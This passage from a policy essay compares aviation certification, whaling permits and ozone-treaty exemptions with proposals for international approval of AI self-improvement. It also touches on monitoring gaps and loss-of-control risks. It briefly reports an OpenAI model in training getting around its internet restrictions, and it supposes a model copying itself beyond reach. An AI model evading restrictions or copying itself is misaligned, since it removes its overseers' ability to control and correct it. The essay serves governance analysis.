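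A certificate could even make matters worse if it required other states to accept the certified state's approvals. Some systems for testing electrical equipment forbid states to repeat each other's tests, so that governments cannot use testing as a trade barrier. If aviation had worked that way, China and Europe might have had to let the 737 MAX keep flying until the FAA grounded it. Trager and colleagues would also let states run their own checks, as the FAA does when it assesses foreign aviation authorities. The 737 MAX case suggests that states should have a firm right to run these checks, including on individual approvals.

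Withdrawing certification would also be too drastic for most disputes. In 2019 foreign regulators grounded one type of aircraft and left the rest of the American system alone. If their only option had been to decertify the whole country and stop trading in its aircraft, they would probably have waited longer. An AI agreement would need a similarly limited measure, such as refusing to rely on one approval or one developer's evidence.

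Foreign regulators had the right to refuse, but they acted late. None of them grounded the aircraft until China did, 133 days after the Lion Air crash. Mutual recognition gave them little reason to look for a mistake until the accidents revealed it.

### How AI differs from aircraft

Aviation regulators share detailed standards and a long accident record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A foreign expert can use these to argue that a particular figure in a safety assessment is wrong, although even aviation's standards handled MCAS, a novel automated system, badly. Nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system, or an agreed test for it. If a foreign regulator rejected an American approval of a self-improvement step, the two countries might be unable to show which of them was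 right.

Grounding an aircraft also stops it from doing harm. China's order of 11 March 2019 removed the danger from Chinese-operated flights within hours, and the planes stayed on the ground while engineers fixed the faulty software. A regulator could order a developer to switch off an AI model, but by then the model might have written training code or chosen data for its successor, which would remain in place. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, the order would not stop the copies.

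The difference that most weakens mutual recognition for AI is that aviation corrects bad approvals after accidents. It took two crashes to expose the bad approval of the 737 MAX, and the world could survive both. An accident that exposed a bad approval of AI self-improvement might be the loss of control that the approval was supposed to prevent.

Finally, each state controls its own airspace, so China could protect people on its territory from the 737 MAX whatever the FAA decided. It could not protect them from a dangerous training run in California because, like the European Commission, it could keep out only the finished model. Other states could only discourage the run, by announcing beforehand that they would not buy the model or anything made with it unless their own experts could review the approval. That would do little to stop a company that could manage without foreign customers,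 or a government building AI for its military, which Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal.

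## Whaling permits and ozone exemptions: who grants exceptions under two treaties

A state that grounded the 737 MAX protected people only in its own airspace. No state could have protected Antarctic whales or the ozone layer with a ban limited to its own territory, so governments agreed to treaties that prohibit an activity everywhere but allow exceptions. The whaling convention lets each state grant exceptions to its own nationals, while the members of the ozone treaty grant them together.

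### The whaling moratorium and Article VIII

Under the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, each member government has one seat on the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which can change the detailed rules by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 the IWC set the commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. This moratorium is still in force.

A government that objects in time to a change in the whaling rules does not have to follow it. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. According to Australia, it did so mainly because it faced American trade sanctions.

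Article VIII provides another exception to the moratorium, for whales killed under a valid special permit. A government may grant its nationals such a permit "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit". The IWC's Scientific Committee reviews each proposal beforehand but can only comment. By contrast, the IWC collectively sets the catch limits for Indigenous peoples who hunt whales for food.

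Japan began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, in the first season after the moratorium took effect for the country. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales. In June 2005, 63 participants in the Scientific Committee declined to review the plan for a larger successor, JARPA II, because the committee had not yet finished its final review of JARPA. The government issued the first permits for JARPA II that November, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

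Japan granted the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that its government subsidised and supervised. The convention allows the sale of meat from research whaling, and the sales helped pay for the research. So the government that approved the whaling had a stake in it, much as a host state would have in its own AI industry.

### Japan's claim that the decision was its own

In May 2010, Australia sued Japan over its whaling in the Antarctic. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan argued that only the whalers' own state could issue a permit, and that this state was best placed to evaluate the research. Japan concluded that the Court could check only whether the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that a permit also had to be objectively reasonable.

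The Court agreed that a state may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it. But it held that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If so, are its design and implementation, including the killing of whales, reasonable for achieving its stated aims?

The Court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision, but it did not ask whether the aims were worthwhile or the methods the best available.

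Australia argued for a stricter rule, with four criteria for scientific research and killing permitted only when no other method would work. The Court accepted neither the criteria nor the limit on killing. Australia had relied partly on IWC resolutions, but the Court would not treat them as an agreed interpretation of the treaty because many had passed without Japan's support.

This would matter for an AI treaty that did not specify who must approve a step. A majority of members could later declare that "approval" meant a regulator's approval, but a state that had voted against the declaration could probably ignore it.

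### Why the research programme failed the test

The Court accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly count as scientific research, but it decided the second question against Japan, mostly because of Japan's own documents.

Japan said it needed more whales than before because JARPA II had more ambitious aims, especially to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model competition among whale species. These aims depended on data from fin, humpback and minke whales. Yet according to the plan, researchers would need at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age at which they matured, and the target for each was 50. The researchers also planned to measure changes over 12 years in fin whales and humpbacks but over six in minke whales, although the whole programme was due for review every six years.

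The choice of period had a large effect on the number of whales. Japan used a standard equation that Australia did not dispute. As a simplified version, suppose researchers want to detect a steady yearly change of size *δ* over *T* years. The number of whales they need each year, *n*, then follows

$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2\, T(T^2-1)}$$

Doubling the period from six years to 12 cuts the number of whales needed each year by a factor of about eight. Japan's own table was close to this. Detecting a yearly fall of 1.5% in the share of mature females that were pregnant required 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 over 12. Over six years, detecting a yearly fall of 1% required 1,617 whales a year, while detecting a fall of 2% required 348.

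The planners could therefore justify a very wide range of catch sizes without a mathematical error, much as Boeing's choice of one extra factor let MCAS meet its safety requirement. The Court left the choice of numbers to scientists, but objected that the plan rarely explained these choices, which consistently led to a total of about 850 minke whales.

The catches further weakened Japan's case. In seven seasons the fleet killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It caught 853 minke whales in the first season, but averaged about 450 a year and caught only 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed much of the shortfall on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire on its main ship, and argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results over a longer period. The Court thought this argument made the target of 850 harder to defend. Japan had never changed its aims or targets to match the catches.

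Japan also produced no evidence that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the catch. By the time of the case, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and had led to two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales in total. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which he said people prized as sashimi.

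### The ruling and the dissents

On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium every year since 2005. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits for JARPA II and issue no more for that programme.

Judges Hisashi Owada, Ronny Abraham, Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf dissented. Owada, who is Japanese, argued that the convention leaves the evaluation of research mainly to the state that issues the permit, and that the Court should have presumed good faith. He and Yusuf also objected that the majority's test of reasonableness did not come from the convention.

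The majority had the better argument on the wording. "Thinks fit" applies to the limits and conditions a government may attach to a permit, not to what counts as research. Otherwise, a government could get around the moratorium by calling any hunt research.

But the dissenters' objection would be stronger in a dispute over AI. Article VIII allows permits only for scientific research, and the Court built its test around that purpose. A treaty that copied the Beijing rule would require a human's approval without saying what the approval was for. A court could check whether someone had approved the step, but it would have no stated purpose to use in judging whether the approval was reasonable.

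### Japan's next programme and its withdrawal

Japan killed no whales for research in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which would take up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and no other species. An expert panel convened by the IWC reported that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan went ahead in December 2015, and the fleet caught 333 whales that season, less than half the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch.

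Japan also made the new programme harder to challenge. The Court had been able to hear Australia's case because both countries had made declarations accepting its jurisdiction. In October 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude disputes about research on, or conservation of, living marine resources, so Australia could no longer sue on the same basis.

In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, and stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

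The judgment ended JARPA II, and Japan designed its next programme with the Court's reasoning in mind. But the Court left the power to issue permits with each state, and Japan could still issue them, narrow the Court's jurisdiction over Japan, and finally leave the whaling convention.

### Exemptions from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members, called parties, to stop producing and consuming chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries had until 1996 to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The parties can allow further production for essential uses.

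*Decision IV/25*, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted in 1992, sets the criteria for essential uses. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for the environment and health. Even then, the parties should permit production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and if existing stocks and recycled supplies are not enough.

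The procedure has four steps:

1. A state nominates a use to the treaty's secretariat at least nine months before the annual Meeting of the Parties, or six months for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.
2. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts, recommends whether to allow the use, how much, for how long and with what controls. It must report at least three months before the meeting.
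3. A working group open to all the parties considers the report.
4. The Meeting of the Parties decides. The rules provide for a two-thirds vote if necessary, but the parties normally decide by consensus.

The best-known essential use of CFCs was as a propellant in asthma inhalers. Exemptions could continue long after the general deadline. UNEP's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists one for a CFC in Russia's aerospace industry among the decisions of 2013, 17 years after the deadline.

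### The American request for methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries were supposed to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, with separate exemptions for critical uses and quarantine.

UNEP's *Decision IX/6* sets criteria for critical uses of methyl bromide that resemble those for essential uses, except that the nominating state itself determines whether losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption". The expert panel does not review that determination, but it does review whether alternatives exist and whether the state is trying to develop them. The state that benefits from the exemption therefore makes part of an otherwise collective decision.

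The United States asked for 10,450 tonnes for 2005. According to IPS, this was more than the country used in 2002 and more than all the other applicants requested combined. The Meeting of the Parties could not agree on the requests in November 2003, so it held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. Diplomats held two rounds of informal talks earlier that month to prepare a compromise. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, counted 114 governments at the Montreal meeting.

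The parties approved about 8,900 tonnes for the United States. About 7,700 could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. A later addition brought the total to about 9,500 tonnes, according to the campaign group PAN North America. This was about 90% of what the United States had requested. The parties refused its request for an exemption covering several years.

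American law allows these exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the parties' decision into effect through a rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004). EPA published a proposal in August, received 15,231 comments by the deadline and issued the final rule on 23 December, nine days before the exemption was due to begin.

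| Step | Exemption for 2005 | Exemption for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States nominates the uses | February 2003 | 15 December 2006 |
| Parties decide | March 2004 | September 2007 |
| EPA issues its final rule | 23 December 2004 | 30 April 2009 |
| Total time | About 22 months | About 28 months |

The parties to the ozone treaty took about nine months to decide on the exemption for 2009, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took another 19. The EPA had little reason to hurry at first, but it still finished four months into 2009. An international body would not necessarily be the slowest part of an approval process for AI self-improvement.

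Environmental groups had warned that letting states cite economic cost would increase the use of methyl bromide, and PAN North America believes it did. American groups also complained that the decision was unfair to Latin American countries that had already cut their use. The parties had agreed to end critical uses eventually, but they gave the largest user most of what it wanted in the first year of the ban.

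The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank over time. The amount approved for the United States for 2005 was about 37% of its 1991 consumption. For 2009 it asked for 19.5%, according to EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, and its last exemption was for 2016. The exemptions remaining for 2020 included 28.98 tonnes for Australian strawberry plants, according to UNEP's *Decision XXX/9*. Each exemption had a limit in tonnes and an end date, so the United States had to justify its needs again each year.

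A state could also use less than the parties allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* for 2005 found that alternatives had become more common since member states drew up their requests, and set the states' total at about 2,777 tonnes.

American courts were less willing to enforce the parties' decisions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA, arguing that the agency's 2004 rule allowed more new production than those decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, holding that the decisions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. If an international body refused to authorize a self-improvement step in California, an American court might likewise enforce the refusal only if Congress had clearly made such refusals binding by law. Giving an international body that power might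 also raise constitutional objections.

### Twenty tonnes in an emergency

A farmer or port with a sudden infestation can't wait nearly two years for permission, so UNEP's *Decision IX/7* lets a state use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the secretariat. The secretariat and the expert panel evaluate the use afterwards, and the next Meeting of the Parties can give guidance on future emergencies, including whether 20 tonnes is the right limit.

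The allowance is only about 0.2% of the American exemption for 2005, but it is generous for a small user. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) shows that in July 2005 the parties agreed critical uses of 9.25 tonnes for Australia and about 9 tonnes for Canada.

An AI treaty might need something similar. Suppose attackers were using a newly discovered flaw in hospital software, and a developer wanted to train its unreleased model further to repair it. A regulator could allow the training up to a fixed amount of computing power, provided the developer reported it immediately and submitted to a review afterwards. The regulator should probably also bar the developer from using the improved model to help develop its successors until the review was over, because a review could not undo that work.

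### The six questions

| Question | Whaling permits | Ozone exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The whalers' own government | The Meeting of the Parties, normally by consensus |
| Can they refuse or stop a step? | Yes, and they can revoke a permit at any time | Yes, or they can allow a smaller amount |
| What do they lose by refusing? | In Japan's case, meat, jobs and the work of an institute it subsidised | Little, and farmers in some countries may gain |
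| What evidence do they see? | The applicant's plan and the Scientific Committee's comments | The state's nomination and the expert panel's recommendation |
| Whom does the decision bind? | The permit holder | The nominating state, which controls its own producers and users |
| Who can review it? | The International Court of Justice, if both states accept its jurisdiction | The next Meeting of the Parties |

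Under both treaties, the governments that decided on exceptions had interests that could bias them. Japan issued permits for whaling that it also sponsored, so it had reasons to approve too much. The other parties to the ozone treaty had little to lose by refusing American requests for exemptions, and strawberry exporters could benefit if Californian growers lost methyl bromide. But the parties granted the United States generous exemptions, perhaps because they valued its cooperation more than a strict limit.

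### What a ban on unapproved AI self-improvement could borrow

If an AI treaty let each host state approve its own developers' steps in AI self-improvement, the whaling case suggests how to make those approvals reviewable. The treaty would need to state which steps a state may approve, such as those whose risk the developer has shown to be acceptably low. It could require a written plan giving the aims, computing power, limits on the AI agents and reasons for each choice. The Court could find fault with JARPA II only because Japan had written down its aims and calculations, and records showed how far the fleet had departed from them.

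The same test could help with exceptions for safety research, such as the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait. A reviewer could ask whether the developer was using more computing power than its stated safety aims reasonably required, and whether it had considered a smaller experiment, without having to decide whether the research was valuable.

Other states would also need a right to sue. Australia sued Japan over whaling as a fellow member of the convention, without having to prove that the whaling had harmed Australia. A state with no AI developer could perhaps do the same under an AI treaty. Members should not be able to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction while remaining in the treaty, as Japan did for marine disputes in 2015.

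An ordinary lawsuit would still be far too slow. The Court ruled more than eight years after the first JARPA II permits and nearly four years after Australia sued. At its pace from July to October 2026, Anthropic would finish training more than 30 models in nearly four years.

The Court can act faster by issuing a temporary order before it decides a case, though Australia did not ask for one against Japan. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine applied, but Russia did not comply. In an AI case, the applicant would need to know about a training run before it started, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the Court's speed.

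Under the ozone treaty, many governments were able to agree on exceptions, even when the applicant was the largest economy. They approved yearly amounts for each category of use without examining every use themselves, and EPA then controlled how American producers and farmers used those amounts. An international body for AI could similarly approve a year's programme of self-improvement research, with limits on computing power and conditions on safeguards, and leave individual training runs to the host state's regulator. It would need to meet more than once a year, and it could bring in expert reviewers before a developer had a finished plan.

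### Where the comparisons fail

Both treaties regulate things that people can count. Each tonne of methyl bromide does roughly the same damage, and a ruling made after 3,600 whales have died can still save the rest. AI self-improvement may not work this way. If Burtsev's epidemic model is roughly right, two runs that use the same computing power could have very different consequences, and one bad approval might do all the harm. A quota would then limit the amount of research without reliably limiting the risk.

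Farmers could also predict in 2006 roughly how many strawberries they would plant in 2009, whereas a developer cannot describe a model two years before training it, because the design will depend on experiments it has not yet run. If the developer had to make a request broad enough to cover this uncertainty, the approvers would learn little about the step they were approving.

Secrecy is another problem. The parties to the ozone treaty asked the secretariat to post summaries of methyl bromide requests on its website within 10 days, according to UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/4*. Governments and campaigners could then question the figures. An equally detailed request for AI self-improvement would be hard to publish, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it redacted METR's report.

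Another difference is that demand for exceptions would probably grow. Requests to use methyl bromide shrank when farmers found other ways to kill pests, as the treaty's parties had expected. Self-improvement has no obvious substitute, and each successful step could make the next one more valuable. A state would come under growing pressure to approve more exceptions or leave the treaty.

The ozone treaty penalizes leaving, because its members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Japan faced no comparable penalty when it left the whaling convention. Its departure mattered less than it might have, because Japan ended its Antarctic hunt anyway and its whalers went back to Japanese waters. A state that left an AI treaty to pursue full RSI could not confine the danger within its own borders.

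## Proposals for an international approving body

No international body has power over AI like that of the ozone treaty's members, who decide together who may keep using a banned chemical. Researchers and campaigners have drafted proposals for several bodies with that kind of power. OpenAI has also proposed an international arrangement, but its proposal explicitly excludes such power.

### A council of two countries

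The most complete design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty with commentary on every article. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

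The treaty sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody may train a model.
- For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10<sup>23</sup>.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and those limits, a developer needs approval.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, it does not.

The upper limit, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is about a thousandth of what it takes to train the best current models. To enforce it, states would put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites, including any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half their top speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored group could exceed the first but would struggle to exceed the second.

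A limit on computation weakens as people find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run at the limit *t* years from now would match a run today of

$$10^{24} \times 3^{t}$$

operations, which reaches 10<sup>27</sup>, the scale of today's best models, in a little over six years. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

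An Executive Council would govern the arrangement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would set the detailed rules. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Technical Body's head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

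A particular run would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Technical Body could also allow exceptions, even above the top limit, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

Other states could join the treaty, and each would have a representative in the division that classifies research. They could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

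Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If anyone appeared to be building superintelligence, any member could respond, normally with sanctions first and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### A ban with no exceptions

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The first phase of its plan consists of national measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In later phases, states would set up international institutions that could survive rivalry between them, and then develop a science of controllable AI.

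According to starship006 (2024), a critic, the plan has four safety conditions. One is "No AIs improving AIs". The others concern AI that can break out of its environment, AI without bounds on what it can do, and AI that could become superhuman at general tasks.

The condition on improvement resembles the Beijing rule but omits the words "explicit human approval". As worded, no engineer, regulator or international council could lift it, so there is no question of whose approval counts. This makes the ban much wider. When ControlAI announced the plan, one reader argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write. The reader answered that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

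The reader's point has become stronger since 2024. At Anthropic, where AI now does much of the research and development, a literal ban would stop the company from working as it normally does. A government that wanted to allow some of this work would have to define a harmless level of AI assistance or appoint someone to grant exceptions, which brings back the question the ban avoided.

In Persuasion in June 2026, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build it. He does not propose a body that could approve exceptions. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* supports national bans on superintelligence even without a treaty, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the government of the country that built it.

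### One laboratory for everyone

Another approach is to let only one organisation do the most dangerous work. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is less sweeping. It suggests four levels:

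1. Low-risk AI needs no international rules.
2. States license higher-risk AI under common safety standards.
3. Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
4. Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there are sufficient safety measures.

A council would make the main political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a way to settle disputes. The states that negotiated the protocol would have to decide the council's membership and voting rules.

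A single laboratory would remove two problems that a regulator cannot easily solve. It would have no rival to race against, and no second laboratory could amplify its gains, as in Burtsev's model. But the laboratory would also be a developer, so if the same council ran it and approved its self-improvement steps, this would again be internal approval, with governments in place of shareholders. The separate agency therefore matters more than the laboratory, and it would need the power to stop the laboratory's work.

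Commercial funding could create the same conflict of interest. *A Narrow Path* also proposes a joint research organisation called GUARD. One reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which would give the approver's own laboratory a commercial reason to hurry.

Scher and colleagues think it is too early for a joint laboratory, because no researchers, whoever employs them, yet know how to make very capable AI share human values. They would consider a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

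### A risk limit that national institutes apply

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review recent treaty proposals and recommend a "conditional" treaty, whose members would pause AI development if their public AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. According to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a developer that wanted to continue would have to show a regulator that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

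This sets a clear burden of proof, and the approver would be independent of the developer. But engineers can calculate such a figure for a reactor, while nobody has the data to do so for AI. An institute that took the number literally would have to refuse every step, and one that accepted a rough argument would be using its own judgment. Different institutes could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

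### OpenAI's standards

On 21 September 2026, the day after one of its models in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI published a proposal for global standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the main passages. The United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through the Commerce Department's CAISI and national industry bodies. The effort would build on AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Kenya but not China.

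The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and how much of a company's research is autonomous. They could also specify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, and how companies should classify and report incidents.

OpenAI writes that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely", but its proposal gives no body the job of judging whether developers have met that condition, or the power to refuse consent. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law.

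OpenAI has taken the same position on US regulation. Its plan for federal law, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but give it no power "to approve or block deployments".

Sam Altman's July 2026 proposal would be slightly easier to enforce. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wants a forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. The forum could punish members by excluding them, but this threat would work better against frontier developers' customers than against the developers, who already own the technology.

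OpenAI's *AI policy window* comes closest to proposing a real approving body. In it, the company promises to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", but it does not promise to follow the resulting decisions.

A technical standard applies in advance to every developer, and a national body decides what to do when one falls short. International consent covers a single step, and someone outside the host state can withhold it. Some designs, such as jurisdictional certification, combine the two. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would ban training above one threshold and have each state regulate its own developers above a lower one.

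| Proposal | What it would stop | Who could permit a step | Could an international body refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research that makes general AI more capable | American and Chinese inspectors, below the limit | Yes, and one country's refusal is enough |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that improves AI | Nobody, as worded | It would have nothing to decide |
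| Framework convention | Very high-risk AI outside a joint laboratory | Presumably the council | Yes |
| Conditional treaty | AI above a set level of risk | National institutes or regulators | No, but national ones could |
| OpenAI's standards | Nothing | No permission needed | No |

Standards would still help an international approver, because inspectors from different countries need an agreed way to measure what they inspect. Scher and colleagues describe one hypothetical path to their treaty that would start with voluntary transparency and later add advance notice of large training runs. Much of OpenAI's proposal would fit those early stages.

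### One request under two designs

Suppose a Californian developer wants its newest model to design and run the research for that model's successor.

Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body's research division would sort restricted research into "prohibited" and "controlled" categories. Finding ways to make a general-purpose model much more capable would probably be prohibited, and nobody could authorize it unless the division reclassified it. The United States or China could veto that change.

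Suppose it classed the project as controlled, because the AI would use only familiar methods. The American government would then have to monitor the work and open it to international review. Before the developer could train the successor, the process would continue:

1. The American government reports the planned run to the Technical Body.
2. Technical Body staff get supervised access to all the training code and data, and an estimate of the computation.
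3. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
4. Each country's inspectors approve the run in writing, ask for changes or refuse.
5. If training begins, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, although it gives a state accused of cheating only five days to explain itself. On 10,000 H100s at half speed, a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, half the limit for a new model, would take about 14 hours, so the wait for inspectors could easily be longer than the training.

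The process has a serious gap because a developer needs approval to train a model but not to run one it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find it much harder to check what an existing model is doing than to detect the training of a new one. In August 2025 they judged that AI was not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but a year later Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. The draft would verify its research ban mainly by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in risky organisations. These methods suit a ban on human research but might miss a few thousand AI agents whose computing looks like ordinary customer use.

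Under OpenAI's standards, the developer would not need outside approval. It would measure how much of the research was autonomous, and the standards might require immediate human review of some of the work. The reviewer could be a company employee, would see only what the company chose to show, and might take hours or days. Under current American law, only the company could block the project. If Congress made the standards law and gave a regulator a veto, the regulator could block it too, but no other country could.

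### Why anyone would want an international approver

The strongest reason for an international body comes from the first section's invented example, in which the developer and its government both approve a step that costs the world a net $100 billion. Only a body that also answers to other countries would have a reason to refuse.

MIRI's council would not fully solve this, because its founding members are the two main host states. Each might refuse to approve the other's steps out of rivalry, but neither would be there to represent anyone else. The framework convention could do better if states without developers had real votes on its council.

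An international rule would also reduce the ground that a country or developer loses to rivals by being cautious. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. An approver with authority over every developer would address OpenAI's complaint that it paused training without knowing its rivals' standards.

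### Delay and deadlock

Under MIRI's draft, a request that gets no response is not approved, so a shortage of inspectors could stall the process. Letting runs start if a deadline passes without a decision would reduce the approval requirement to a veto. Keeping inspectors at the main data centres permanently and deciding routine cases in advance would probably be better. The draft already lets the Technical Body presume approval for some kinds of training.

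How much delay matters depends on the risk. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept. At that level of risk, losing a few years of progress is a small sacrifice. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 would worry more about delayed medicines.

A single member could also block everything. If each of *n* members independently objects to a request with probability *q*, the chance that all of them accept it is

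$$(1-q)^n$$

If approval had to be unanimous and each member independently had a 10% chance of rejecting a request, a council of two would approve 81% of requests and a council of ten only 35%. Real governments would not decide independently, and they could trade votes, but the example shows why a larger council would find consensus harder. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept it because other countries could outvote them on requests from their own companies.

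Scher and colleagues want the limits to be hard to relax, and requiring consensus achieves that. But their draft also requires consensus for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. As written, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other through its intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids hiding activity from them.

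### Secrets

Anthropic's worry about publishing METR's evidence would apply to foreign inspectors too. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building, and the Technical Body would log access. But the Technical Body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Californian developer would reasonably expect anything the Technical Body learned about the developer's methods to reach the Chinese government.

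The approved list limits the damage from leaks, since a developer using only known methods has fewer secrets to lose. But the training data could still be valuable, and inspectors could remember what they saw. Jurisdictional certification would avoid this problem only because its international staff would never see the self-improvement step.

### States outside the agreement

A ban that some states ignore could leave the least careful developer in the lead. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to bring in nearly every other state, by offering security and access to AI and by threatening sanctions.

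The plan's last resort, military force, is its most dangerous part. A strike on a data centre could start a war, and the evidence for it might be wrong. The plan includes force on the grounds that states would consider such strikes anyway, so agreeing on limits is safer. A state that used force would have to publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action afterwards, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

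### Voters and concentrated power

International inspectors are not elected, so a citizen who thought that an approval was reckless, or that a refusal had led to deaths, could at most vote against their own government, and Chinese citizens could not do even that. Many treaty bodies have the same weakness, but their decisions are seldom as important. The approving body could publish its reasons and report to national parliaments, though it would have to leave out the most sensitive evidence.

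Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Under their plan, an international body would at least divide that control among governments.

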